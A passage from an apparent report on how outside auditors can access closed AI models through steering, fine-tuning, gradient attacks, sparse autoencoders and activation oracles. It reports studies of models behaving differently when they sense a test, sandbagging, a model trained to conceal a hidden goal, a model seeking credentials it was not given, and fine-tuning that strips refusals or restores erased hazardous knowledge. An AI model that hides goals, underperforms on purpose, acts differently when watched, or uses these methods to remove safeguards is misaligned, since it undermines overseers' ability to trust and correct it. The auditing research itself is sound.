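The auditor can avoid the transfer by training the probe on the server. The 10,000 scores then take about 20 kilobytes. But scores can reveal the activations, which may in turn reveal something about the weights. Each score is one equation in 7,168 unknowns, so an auditor who got precise scores from 7,168 suitably different probes on the same token could solve for every activation. To prevent this, a developer would have to limit the number of probes per input or round the scores.

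### Making a steering vector

A probe shows that the activations contain some information, but the model may not use it. An auditor can test this by changing the activations and observing what the model does.

The usual recipe starts with pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as whether they describe a test. The auditor runs both prompts, subtracts one set of activations from the other at a chosen layer, and averages the differences over all the pairs. The result is the steering vector, v. While the model writes, the server replaces the activations h at that layer with

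h + αv

A positive α strengthens the property and a negative α suppresses it. In the two-activation example, lies and honest replies differed by (2, 0). Subtracting this vector from the average lie, (3, 2), gives the average honest reply, (1, 2).

| Task | Operations on the model | What leaves the server |
|---|---|---|
| Train a probe on the auditor's machine | read activations | 143 MB for 10,000 examples |
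| Train a probe on the server | read activations, run the auditor's code | 20 KB of scores |
| Make a steering vector from 100 pairs | read activations | 2.9 MB per layer, or nothing if the server does the averaging |
| Steer the model | write activations, sample text | the reply |

The strength, α, is hard to choose. Too small a change does nothing, and too large a change makes the model write nonsense. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a case in which the model searched for login credentials it had not been given. Strengthening an activation direction associated with unsafe and risky code made the model stop, call the task unsafe and refuse. Suppressing that direction also reduced the searching, but the model then did the task by ordinary means. In some other settings, moderate strengthening increased the bad behaviour and greater strengthening reduced it. An auditor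 who tried only one strength could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about what a direction does.

### Suppressing test awareness in two Claude models

Anthropic has used steering to measure how test awareness affects behaviour, by suppressing the model's internal representations of being tested.

For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic made four vectors from contrasting prompts. One pair contrasted an assistant being tested through a simulated conversation with an assistant simply having a conversation. As a control, Anthropic also made vectors from irrelevant pairs, such as a train arriving at a station and one leaving it. It subtracted each vector from the activations at every layer, scaled to a tenth of the typical size of the middle layer's activations. This was about the largest size that didn't make the model produce strange output. Another Claude model then ran test conversations with the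 steered model and scored its behaviour.

Only the vector for testing versus conversation had much effect. Steering with it made Opus 4.6 less likely to mention that it was being tested and moderately more likely to misbehave, mostly by cooperating with misuse and with harmful instructions from the operator. The misbehaviour rate rose above that of unsteered Claude Opus 4.5 but stayed below that of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In separate tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, misbehaviour stayed near zero with every vector. Scores on two biology tests stayed about the same under steering, so Anthropic found no sign of sandbagging there.

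The rise in cooperation with misuse has two plausible explanations. Opus 4.6 may refuse more during tests because it recognises them, in which case ordinary tests understate the risk. Or, as Anthropic suggests, wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model spots misuse, including with real users. Suppressing the vector on real misuse attempts could help distinguish the two explanations. Cooperation should change little if the model recognises only tests, but rise if suspicion helps it spot misuse in general. Outside auditors would need real user requests as well as write access.

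Anthropic also checked for unspoken awareness of the test by running an activation oracle, a model that describes another model's activations in words, on 50 random tokens from each blackmail transcript. Steering nearly eliminated spoken awareness and substantially reduced unspoken awareness, but the unspoken rate remained fairly high. The near-zero blackmail rate therefore does not establish how Opus 4.6 would behave if it had no suspicion at all.

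Anthropic repeated the experiment on an early version of Mythos Preview with three new vectors, for awareness of tests, sensitivity to monitoring, and behaving differently when observed. Misbehaviour again rose moderately, mainly because the model cooperated more with misuse, but it stayed below the rates for unsteered Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Deception scores rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10. Anthropic did not repeat these steering tests on the released version, which may differ.

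### Reading awareness that the model does not mention

Steering shows the effect of test awareness, but an auditor also needs to know how common it is. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic first removed conversations that openly mentioned testing or monitoring. It then used an activation verbalizer, which, like the oracle, turns activations into written descriptions. The verbalizer read the activations just before each of the model's replies, where the model often stores information about what it will write. A language model then judged whether each description showed awareness of a test.

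The model showed awareness of being tested in 7.6 percent of its turns. Apollo Research cites a breakdown of 6.5 percent unspoken and 0.8 percent spoken, which leaves 0.3 percent in which both the text and the activations showed awareness. An auditor who read only the text would have caught about one case in seven. Another 9.4 percent of turns were ambiguous. Unspoken awareness appeared at least once in 28.7 percent of the conversations.

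These figures depend on the verbalizer's accuracy. Anthropic checked this on about 2,700 turns from its staff's coding sessions, and the verbalizer flagged awareness in seven, or 0.3 percent. That suggests few false alarms, but Anthropic warns that the rate could be higher in real, higher-stakes situations, which look more like its tests.

Anthropic also built a linear probe, but the percentages do not come from it. It built the probe from prompts that either announced a test or described the same situation without announcing one. The probe was somewhat noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbalizer. It may have learned to recognise the announcement, which would not help detect when the model works out for itself that it is being tested. Auditors with remote access could also use an activation oracle, a specially trained version of the model that describes saved activations. vLLM-Lens can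 run one by inserting the activations into it.

Evidence from later models is mixed on whether awareness of being tested makes a model behave well. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model's activations largely distinguish tests from real use, but this had so far affected behaviour only modestly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes cases in which the model's activations suggested it recognised a test of whether it would refuse, but it complied with the request anyway. In other cases, it recognised a test without saying so and behaved well. Most of these cases come from an early version of the model and from transcripts that monitoring had already flagged, so they do not show how common either pattern is.

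### Whether outside auditors can get this access

Apparently no developer offers outside auditors a remote endpoint for reading or steering the activations of a proprietary model. NDIF's *The Fabric* describes ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as services whose users cannot observe or alter the internal computation. In May 2026, Apollo Research was still asking for endpoints that support steering. It wants any developer that suppresses a model's awareness of being tested during its own tests to give outside auditors an equivalent function, unless the developer can show that the auditors do not need it.

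Security is a bigger obstacle to remote access than technology. vLLM-Lens already handles models with a trillion parameters, and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe Garçon, a system Anthropic built for its own researchers to inspect and modify large models on a remote cluster. But an endpoint that accepted any steering vector would let its user try to suppress refusals, as Anthropic itself did in the biology tests on Opus 4.6.

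A developer could reduce that risk by offering only a switch that applies its own vector against test awareness, but the resulting evidence would be weaker. Three of Anthropic's four vectors for Opus 4.6 did little, and an auditor given only one of those might wrongly conclude that test awareness did not matter. To interpret a null result, the auditor would need several vectors, random controls and a way to check from the activations whether awareness had fallen. The auditor would also have to trust that the server had applied the vector, which is one reason to run the same tools in an enclave.

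## Remote training services: fine-tuning and gradient-based attacks

In remote fine-tuning, the customer supplies training data, the provider trains a version of the model on it, and the customer sends prompts to the result. Companies have sold this service to ordinary customers for years, even though it changes a model's weights, but apparently none lets outsiders steer the activations of a proprietary model. An auditor can use remote fine-tuning to learn what a model would do after further training, without seeing its weights.

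### What training services expose

OpenAI's service offers a few fixed methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the customer supplies prompts with correct replies. In preference fine-tuning, each prompt comes with a better and a worse reply. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a method in which the customer supplies prompts and a grader, a program that scores replies. OpenAI samples several replies to each prompt and trains the model towards the higher-scoring ones. Customers can adjust settings such as batch size and learning rate, and use checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved during training. They cannot write their own loss function or download the weights.

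OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on 7 May 2026, and nobody will be able to start a new job from 6 January 2027. An auditor who signs up today as an ordinary customer therefore cannot fine-tune any OpenAI model. The available models are also old. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists only GPT-4.1 and its two smaller versions, and o4-mini, the only model with reinforcement fine-tuning, was scheduled to shut down on 23 October 2026.

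Tinker, from the American start-up Thinking Machines Lab, gives the customer far more control. The customer writes the training loop on their own computer and calls four functions, which generate text, compute gradients, update the weights and save a checkpoint (Thinking Machines Lab, *One Year of Tinker*, 2026). The customer can choose a ready-made loss function or write one. A custom loss works without the customer's code reaching the server (Thinking Machines Lab, *Custom Loss Functions*).

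1. The server runs the training text through the model and returns the log-probability of each target token.
2. The customer's computer calculates the loss from these numbers, along with the derivative of the loss with respect to each one.
3. The customer's computer sends back the derivatives, and the server uses them to compute the weight gradients.

This works because of the chain rule. If ℓ₁, ℓ₂, … are the log-probabilities, the gradient of the loss L with respect to a weight w is

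∂L/∂w = (∂L/∂ℓ₁)(∂ℓ₁/∂w) + (∂L/∂ℓ₂)(∂ℓ₂/∂w) + …

The customer can compute the first factor in each product, but only the server can compute the other. In the toy network, "no" has a log-probability of −2.13. If the loss is the square of that number, the customer only has to send the derivative, 2 × (−2.13) = −4.26. With the extra forward pass, a training step uses 1.5 times as much computation and can take up to three times as long.

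With this design, an auditor can work on a secret model without anyone inspecting the auditor's code, because the code never runs beside the weights. The service also scores text that the auditor wrote, which many chat endpoints no longer do. Its main restriction is that the loss can depend only on log-probabilities. An auditor could not, for example, use a loss that trains the model to lie and also penalizes it for triggering a lie-detection probe, because the probe reads activations.

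Tinker mostly serves open-weight models, from 4 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker* confirms that customers can download the weights they have trained. It is therefore more a working example of a training interface than a way to access closed models. At least one model was briefly an exception. 智东西's *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026), a Chinese news article of 6 November, reports that developers could already train the lab's own 594-billion-parameter model, Inkling 2 Small, whose weights were due for release the following week.

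A developer could get such an interface without sending its model to Thinking Machines Lab. Twinkle's *Tinker Client* describes separate server software that accepts the same calls, and the hosting company Fireworks AI offers the same custom-loss function.

### Full fine-tuning and low-rank adapters

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in a model. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix W, the model uses

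W′ = W + BA

where B is a tall, thin matrix and A is a short, wide one. The number of columns in B, which equals the number of rows in A, is the rank. For a matrix of 7,168 by 7,168 at rank 16:

- full fine-tuning trains 7,168 × 7,168 = 51,380,224 numbers;
- LoRA trains 7,168 × 16 + 16 × 7,168 = 229,376 numbers, or 0.45 percent as many.

In exchange for this saving, LoRA is less flexible than full fine-tuning, because every row of the change BA is a weighted sum of the same 16 rows of A. Thinking Machines Lab believes that LoRA performs as well as full fine-tuning for many important uses, especially in reinforcement learning, and Tinker offers only LoRA. Microsoft uses a similar low-rank method in its own service.

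Adapters let a provider serve many customers from one copy of the original model, with a small file for each customer. They also suit audits of a secret model, because the developer can delete the adapter afterwards and be certain that the original weights never changed.

### Why auditors fine-tune

A model may score low on a test of dangerous knowledge because it lacks the knowledge, refuses to share it or sandbags (deliberately underperforms). The developer may also have used unlearning, a kind of training meant to erase knowledge, without fully removing it. A little further training can often distinguish a real lack of knowledge from the other cases, because restoring a suppressed ability is easier than teaching a new one.

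Auditors also fine-tune models to estimate what an attacker could do. This matters most for open-weight models, but it also matters for closed ones because their weights can be stolen. If the developer offers a public fine-tuning service, any customer who gets past its checks can also fine-tune the model.

An auditor who suspects sandbagging needs to know whether the model had the ability before the training started. If training on 64 short texts that do not contain the answers raises a score from chance to near the model's original level, the model must have kept most of the knowledge, but if the same rise takes thousands of worked examples, the training may have taught it. This distinction matters less when estimating what an attacker could do, since the attacker ends up with a capable model either way.

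### How gradient-based attacks search

In a gradient-based attack, the attacker chooses a target, such as a high probability for a harmful answer, and uses gradients to find a change that moves the model towards it. In the toy network, "yes" leads by 2 and the gradient of that lead with respect to the activation is 2. Lowering the activation by 1 will therefore erase the lead, and lowering it further will put "no" ahead. The attacker learns this from one gradient, without trying other values. In a real model the gradient varies from point to point, so the attacker takes many small steps.

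A gradient-based attack can search for a perturbation of the model's activations, which requires gradients with respect to those activations and permission to overwrite them. No user could type such a perturbation, but it may expose a weakness that some prompt could also trigger. Searching for a prompt instead requires gradients with respect to the input embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the prompt's tokens. Tokens cannot change in small steps, so the gradient can only roughly rank possible replacements, and the search tests the promising ones with ordinary forward passes.

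Without gradients, an attacker could estimate the same information by changing each input number slightly and rerunning the model. A 20-token prompt in a model of width 7,168 has 143,360 input numbers, so this takes 143,361 forward passes, whereas computing the gradient takes one forward and one backward pass. Ordinary endpoints don't allow these small changes because they accept only whole tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000, there are about two million ways to replace a single token in that prompt, and a gradient ranks them all at once.

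Some black-box attacks avoid the many passes needed to approximate the gradient. For example, another language model can rewrite the prompt based on earlier replies, and such searches can take fewer passes than gradient-guided ones.

Neither commercial design supports the gradient searches. Thinking Machines Lab's *TrainingClient*, which lists Tinker's training calls, includes no call for gradients with respect to inputs or activations. A developer could offer a safer version of the search by running it on its own server and returning only the prompt it finds.

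### Eleven attacks on models that had "forgotten" biology

The best evidence that fine-tuning improves audits comes from Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They used eight unlearning methods to suppress hazardous biology knowledge in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model. They saved eight checkpoints per method and added one published model, for a total of 65 models. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five attacks that change only the prompt and six that tamper with activations or weights.

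| Attacks | What they need from the model | Forward / backward passes | Possible through Tinker's interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two gradient-guided prompt searches | input gradients | 2,560–25,600 / 10–50 | no |
| Prompt search guided by token scores | next-token scores | 630 / 0 | probably |
| Prompts improved by another model | text | 1,920 / 0 | yes |
| A handwritten prompt | text | none | yes |
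| Perturbed embeddings; perturbed activations | gradients and write access | 600 / 600 each | no |
| Pruning (deleting the least important weights) | activations and direct weight edits | 224 / 0 | no |
| LoRA on biology texts; LoRA on harmless text | adapter updates | 1–16 / 1–16 | yes |
| Full fine-tuning | updates to all weights | 1–16 / 1–16 | no |

The pass counts somewhat understate the compute fine-tuning requires. They appear to count a batch of up to 64 texts as one pass, and the paper's settings also include LoRA runs of 50 steps. Even so, fine-tuning took little compute and was by far the most effective attack.

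The test used multiple-choice questions on which guessing scores 25 percent. The scores for three of the unlearning methods were as follows.

| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Fluency (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
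| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

Representation rerouting sends a model's activations on dangerous topics in unrelated directions. The model still scored close to chance after five kinds of prompt attack, so an auditor using only prompts might reasonably have concluded that the knowledge was gone. However, tampering restored nearly all of it. Tamper Attack Resistance withstood tampering much better because it trains the model against simulated fine-tuning, but the resulting model had difficulty writing fluently.

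A single update to all the weights, using 64 texts on non-hazardous biology, raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight unlearning methods. So few texts are very unlikely to have taught the model the answers, so the result is good evidence that unlearning had hidden the knowledge rather than removed it. The result is also a problem for providers that rely on filtering training data, because the texts contained nothing that a filter for dangerous biology is designed to catch.

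Che and colleagues also tested whether tampering can warn of prompt attacks that nobody has invented yet. The better of LoRA and full fine-tuning matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. It also matched or beat a private UK AISI attack, which most of the researchers could not see, on 60 of the models. An auditor could therefore use the score after fine-tuning as a cautious estimate of what future prompts might bring out. Adding tampering results to prompt results also improved predictions of the worst prompt attack's success, raising the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83 with four predictors.

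However, the cautious estimate can be far too high. For Erasure of Language Memory it was 71 percent, while the best known prompt reached 38 percent. For a closed model that users cannot fine-tune, the true value could lie anywhere between the two figures, so the higher one is not a forecast. The estimate also used the better result from LoRA and full fine-tuning, and an auditor with a LoRA-only service could not run full fine-tuning.

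The results may not carry over to other settings. All the models came from one small Llama model. Success at restoring answers on the main test did not strongly predict results on a different biology test from UK AISI, so the method seems better at anticipating new attacks than new tasks. A parallel experiment used nine models, eight of which were trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning again tended to beat prompts, but nine models were too few to show whether success at one predicted success at the other.

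### OpenAI's worst-case version of gpt-oss

OpenAI applied the same idea on a much larger scale before releasing the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker with machine learning expertise, good training software and at least $1 million of computing time, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

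The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero and left its general abilities intact. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and to answer expert questions, including questions about laboratory protocols into which another model had inserted errors. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the player breaks into a practice system to find hidden text.

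The biology training made a large difference on one test, about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the trained model exceeded the human experts' score of about 20 percent. The trained model still fell short of experts at debugging protocols. It scored one point higher than a version of OpenAI's o3 that did not refuse on one of OpenAI's four biology tests, and lower on the other three. On four further tests run with SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3.

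After the cybersecurity training, scores on professional challenges rose only slightly, within the margin of error, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so the training had no refusals to remove. It failed mostly for general reasons, such as managing time badly and abandoning promising approaches too soon.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed this work and concluded that the model did not reach the "High" capability level in either field. In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. The researchers also compared the model with open-weight rivals and judged that it added little to what was already available. They did not fine-tune the rivals, so the comparison, if anything, overstates what gpt-oss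 added.

OpenAI's own staff chose the attacker's budget, the data and the tests, so the study was not an outside audit, but it is a good model for one. Tinker now offers gpt-oss models, so outsiders could repeat the study with their own choices. Small fine-tuning jobs are cheap. 智东西 describes a demonstration in which Inkling 2 Small fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model by itself, including preparing the data and comparing training methods, in just over four hours for $426. Outsiders would find it much harder to match OpenAI's training software and private datasets.

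### Why a failed fine-tune is weak evidence

An auditor who brings out an ability by fine-tuning has shown that the model can acquire or recover it with a known amount of effort, but a failure shows only that one particular attempt did not work.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their study. Their datasets were fairly small, and the cybersecurity set contained no previously unknown flaws in real software. The model had only basic tools. They also did not try retraining it on the dangerous biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data. Every model scored zero on the network tests, so those tests could not show whether training helped a little.

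Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that the model sometimes shows. Suppose a model succeeds at a task once in 100,000 attempts, either because it is weak at the task or because it is holding back. If the auditor's training run samples 10,000 attempts, it has about a 10 percent chance of including any successes. In the other 90 percent of cases, a grader that rewards only success gives every attempt the same score, which provides no learning signal. Supervised fine-tuning avoids this problem but requires correct examples, which may not be available for a task that the auditor's own experts can't do.

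Repeated tries can also reveal abilities that may not show up in a single try. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would solve 75 percent of the professional challenges if it had 367 tries at each. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many tries, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could not.

Fine-tuning through a commercial service can also fail because the provider filters the training data. An auditor who wants to remove a model's refusals needs training data full of harmful requests and compliant replies, which the filter should reject. The auditor learns nothing about the model from a rejected job. Charnock and colleagues therefore include "unfiltered fine-tuning" in their list of access methods. Harmless data sometimes works, as the unlearning experiments showed, but if it fails, the auditor cannot tell whether more direct data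 would have worked.

The auditor can strengthen a negative result with a positive control. The developer, or a neutral third party, hides a known ability in a copy of the model, and the auditor checks whether fine-tuning with the same data, budget and settings recovers it. The sandbagging game in the next section tests elicitation methods this way. If fine-tuning recovers the planted ability but no other hidden ability, the negative result deserves more weight, although a real model might hide an ability differently.

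### What gradients and adapters can leak

Gradients reveal more than text or log-probabilities. In the toy network, the gradient of the "yes" logit with respect to the activation is 3, which is the secret output weight. In a large model, the gradient of a token's logit with respect to the final activations is likewise that token's row of output weights, so an auditor could read the last layer exactly, one token at a time. Carlini and colleagues needed many more queries to recover that layer from logits, and they recovered it only up to an unknown matrix.

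Weight gradients reveal activations instead. The gradient of the "yes" logit with respect to its output weight equals the activation, 1. In a large model, the gradient for one token at one layer is a table whose rows are each a multiple of the activations entering that layer. Charnock and colleagues warn that access to both might let someone recover embedding layers or other weights.

Egress limits help with large gradients but not small ones. The full gradient of a trillion-parameter model is as large as the model, about two terabytes at two bytes per parameter, so it could not leave unnoticed. The input gradient for a 20-token prompt is only 287 kilobytes, and no sensible limit on volume would stop it. A developer would have to withhold such gradients or keep the search on the server.

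It is unclear whether Tinker returns gradients. Thinking Machines Lab lists them among the results of its gradient call, but Tinkex, a third-party version of Tinker's software, has no field for them. A custom loss does not require gradients to leave the server, since the customer only needs log-probabilities back.

Downloaded adapters reveal some of the same information about gradients, because each adapter is the sum of its training updates. A customer who downloaded an adapter after a single step could learn the signs of some gradients. Their sizes would be hidden, because the usual optimiser, Adam, makes the first update about the same size for every weight. After hundreds of steps on varied text, the individual updates become hard to separate. A developer with secret weights could keep the adapter and let the auditor sample from the trained model, which is how OpenAI's service works.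 The auditor would then need separate access to activations to find out what the training had changed inside the model.

The auditor's own materials are also sensitive. Charnock and colleagues point out that a dataset used to remove a model's safeguards could help an attacker if it leaked. An adapter that removes them is useless without the original weights, but anyone can get those for an open-weight model.

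### Which outsiders have fine-tuned closed models

Outside researchers have fine-tuned models through remote services as customers. Che and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which ten training examples were enough to jailbreak GPT-3.5, and Charnock and colleagues mention that Microsoft's cloud offered fine-tuning of GPT-4o. These researchers worked on models already on sale, under the same filters as other customers. OpenAI's closure of its own fine-tuning service is now ending that route for its models. The closure also removes one of the threats that such research measured, which is that customers could use the service to strip a model's safeguards.

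Fine-tuning access before release does not seem to be standard for auditors, since Apollo Research was still asking for it in 2026. A version trained to refuse less, like the GPT-5.5 version that government testers received, saves the auditor from having to remove refusals and carries little risk of leaking weights. But the developer decides what to train away and how thoroughly, so an auditor who suspects that the model is hiding a particular skill cannot train it on that skill to find out.

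## Sparse autoencoders and the hidden-objective audits

Researchers can compare kinds of access by planting a secret in a model and seeing which auditors find it. In the best-known experiment of this kind, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025). Four human teams investigated the model without knowing the goal, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

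### How Anthropic planted the secret

The model was a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden goal of exploiting errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's replies during training. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe its training in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The model was first trained on synthetic documents about an invented research paper from the University of Oxford. The invented paper listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate and a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. An auditor who notices the preference for chocolate still has to find the hidden goal that links it to the model's other odd habits.

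An auditor could look for that cause in the training data, where the invented paper appears in plain text, or in the model's activations. The early successes relied on the data. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that the company's earlier interpretability tools worked by helping the auditor trace the odd behaviour back to the documents that caused it. In a 2025 version of the game with AI agents as auditors, the agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the model's own training data but failed with one trained on text that left out the invented documents.

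Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later ran the game with different combinations of tools and data, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditing agent. When the agent could search the text from the first stage, it often typed "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. Agents that could search the data from both stages did worse, because they treated the later training as the source of the fault and mostly searched its data. Agents without access to any training data won less than 3 percent of the time, even with an SAE trained on generic text.

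In this game, access to the training data was far more useful than access to activations through an SAE. But the data contained documents that explained the hidden objective, and Anthropic points out that a real model's misalignment may come from very rare data or from no specific data at all.

### How an SAE learns its features

Many researchers believe that models store more concepts than they have activations, so a single activation rarely has one clear meaning. An SAE tries to separate the concepts. It converts the list of activations h into a much longer list of feature strengths f, then tries to rebuild h from them:

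f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W₂ is the direction in the activations that one feature stands for. Training adjusts both matrices and both constants to reduce the loss

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt activations. The second is a charge for using features, and λ sets the price.

Suppose a model has two activations, h = (3, 4), and the SAE has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can rebuild h exactly from the first two features, with strengths 3 and 4, or from the third alone, with strength 5. The penalty is λ times the sum of the strengths, so if λ is 0.1, it is 0.7 for the pair and 0.5 for the single feature, and training favours the single feature. All three directions are kept at length 1 because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making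 the directions longer and the strengths smaller. Some newer SAEs have no penalty and instead keep a fixed number of the strongest features.

The features have no labels, so an auditor or another language model reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and guesses what it represents. The auditor can then run prompts through the model, see which features are active and investigate the strange ones. In AuditBench, one model had a hidden scepticism towards AI regulation. An agent that could only chat with this model identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. With an SAE, the agent identified it in 8 of 16, because features about AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy.

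### Fourteen terabytes of activations

Training an SAE can take a billion tokens or more. As noted earlier, one layer of a model 7,168 numbers wide produces 14.3 kilobytes of activations per token, so a billion tokens produce 14.3 terabytes. That is about 20 times the size of a model with 700 billion parameters, which takes up 0.7 terabytes when stored at one byte per parameter.

A 100-megabit-per-second connection could transfer the activations for a billion tokens in about 13 days. But an egress limit loose enough to permit this would also let someone copy the weights 20 times over. If the developer capped egress at 7 gigabytes, or 1 percent of the size of the weights, the auditor would get activations for about 490,000 tokens, roughly one two-thousandth of the billion.

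SAE training therefore has to run beside the model, where the software can discard each batch of activations after using it instead of storing all 14 terabytes. For a billion tokens and a model with 700 billion parameters, the forward passes would cost only about $2,900. They take about two arithmetic operations per parameter per token, or 1.4 × 10²¹ operations in total. A GPU that sustains 400 trillion operations per second would need about 970 hours, at $3 an hour. Many large models would cost less because they use only some of their parameters for each token.

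The trained SAE is much smaller than the data. With 16 features for every activation, its two matrices hold 1.6 billion numbers, or 3.3 gigabytes at two bytes each.

### Who trains the SAE

| Arrangement | What the auditor chooses | What leaves the developer's machines | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The auditor's training code runs beside the model | training text, layer and design | a 3.3 GB file, or only feature strengths | someone has to check the code and the file |
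| The developer trains the SAE and serves its features | prompts | about 300 bytes per token for the 50 strongest features | the developer's choices limit what the SAE can find |
| The auditor uses an open model | everything | nothing | the results describe a different model |

The first arrangement is the most useful to an auditor and the hardest to secure. A 3.3-gigabyte file could hold about half a percent of the weights, so the developer would want to confirm that the file is an SAE, or not let it leave. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes a secure on-site environment for four outside organisations, including the interpretability company Goodfire. Auditors could in principle train SAEs in an environment like that.

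If the developer trains the SAE, nobody has to check an auditor's code, but the developer could choose ordinary training text in good faith and end up with an SAE that misses what the auditor is looking for. In the hidden-goal experiments, an SAE trained on text without the Oxford documents did not help agents find the secret. The auditor would therefore need some say over the SAE's training text, and preferably access to the model's own training data.

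Open models are useful for practicing SAE audits. AuditBench and *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) both used Goodfire's public SAE for Llama 3.3 70B to study fine-tuned versions of that model. Taylor and colleagues caution that features are generally not comparable between SAEs for different models, so an auditor could not apply Goodfire's SAE to a closed model with a different origin.

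A released SAE would reveal some things about the model, though it would not let anyone run it. The shape of the SAE's matrices gives the model's hidden width. Its features form a rough catalogue of the concepts the model uses, and the example texts behind their names could expose private training data or users' conversations. Anyone who can write activations could also use a refusal feature as a steering direction. An auditor who has W₂ and b₂ can turn served features back into approximate activations with the second equation above, so a developer that wants to keep activations secret should not provide both the features and W₂.

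Auditors might not need SAEs. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a 2026 essay published by Goodfire, Cammarata argues that most neurons in modern models, even those with trillions of parameters, are understandable as they are, though he calls this a working hypothesis. If he is right, auditors could skip training SAEs, but they would need to read neurons inside the layers, which a tool limited to the residual stream does not return.

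### Tools that describe activations in words

Activation oracles, which Anthropic used to look for unspoken test awareness in Opus 4.6, can also answer an auditor's questions. The auditor inserts a saved activation into an early layer of the oracle and types a question. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained oracles to answer questions about conversations, do simple classification tasks and predict the text before or after the activation. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asked an oracle whether a model believed it was in evaluation or deployment. The researchers asked the question with the options in both orders, in case the oracle was biased towards the last one, and compared the logits for the two answers.

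The oracle's answer may not describe what the model was thinking. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that. The auditor would then learn only what a careful reader could work out from the transcript. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found in tests that simple rewording shifted an oracle's scores by about 10 percent in either direction, and that oracles sometimes invented explanations with great confidence. A leading question makes this worse because it suggests an answer.

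A natural language autoencoder (NLA) works without a question. Like an SAE, it compresses activations and rebuilds them, but the compressed form is text. It uses two modified copies of the model. The activation verbalizer, which Anthropic also used to study test awareness in Mythos Preview, writes a description z of an activation h. The reconstructor reads z and tries to recover h. Training reduces the average of

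L = ‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstructor's output. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. The researchers measured progress by the share of the variance in the activations that the reconstructor recovered, where always guessing the average activation scores 0 and a perfect copy scores 1. The NLAs scored 0.3 to 0.4 after practising on summaries written by Claude, and 0.6 to 0.8 after the full training.

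In the hidden-goal game, agents with an NLA but no training data won 12 to 15 percent of the time. Some of the NLA's descriptions mentioned the Oxford study, although the text used to train the NLA did not. The NLA started as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained what that model had learned about the study.

A success rate of 13 percent is low for a single audit. Ten independent attempts would have about a 75 percent chance of including at least one success, but an auditor without an answer key would still have to recognise the correct report among the ten. The choice of layer also mattered, as the successful NLA read a layer just before the middle of the model. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model often mentioned individual biases but never the reward models behind them, so a developer that gave auditors access only to that later layer could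 have accidentally hidden the link between the biases and the reward models.

NLAs need a lot of compute. Reinforcement learning for an NLA on the open model Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 GPUs. Each description is about 500 tokens long, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

A verbalizer is a modified copy of the whole model, so releasing it would in effect release the weights. The developer could instead run the verbalizer on its own machines and give the auditor only the text descriptions. The auditor would then have to trust that the descriptions came from the right model and had not been edited.

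### Test awareness in 16 percent of transcripts

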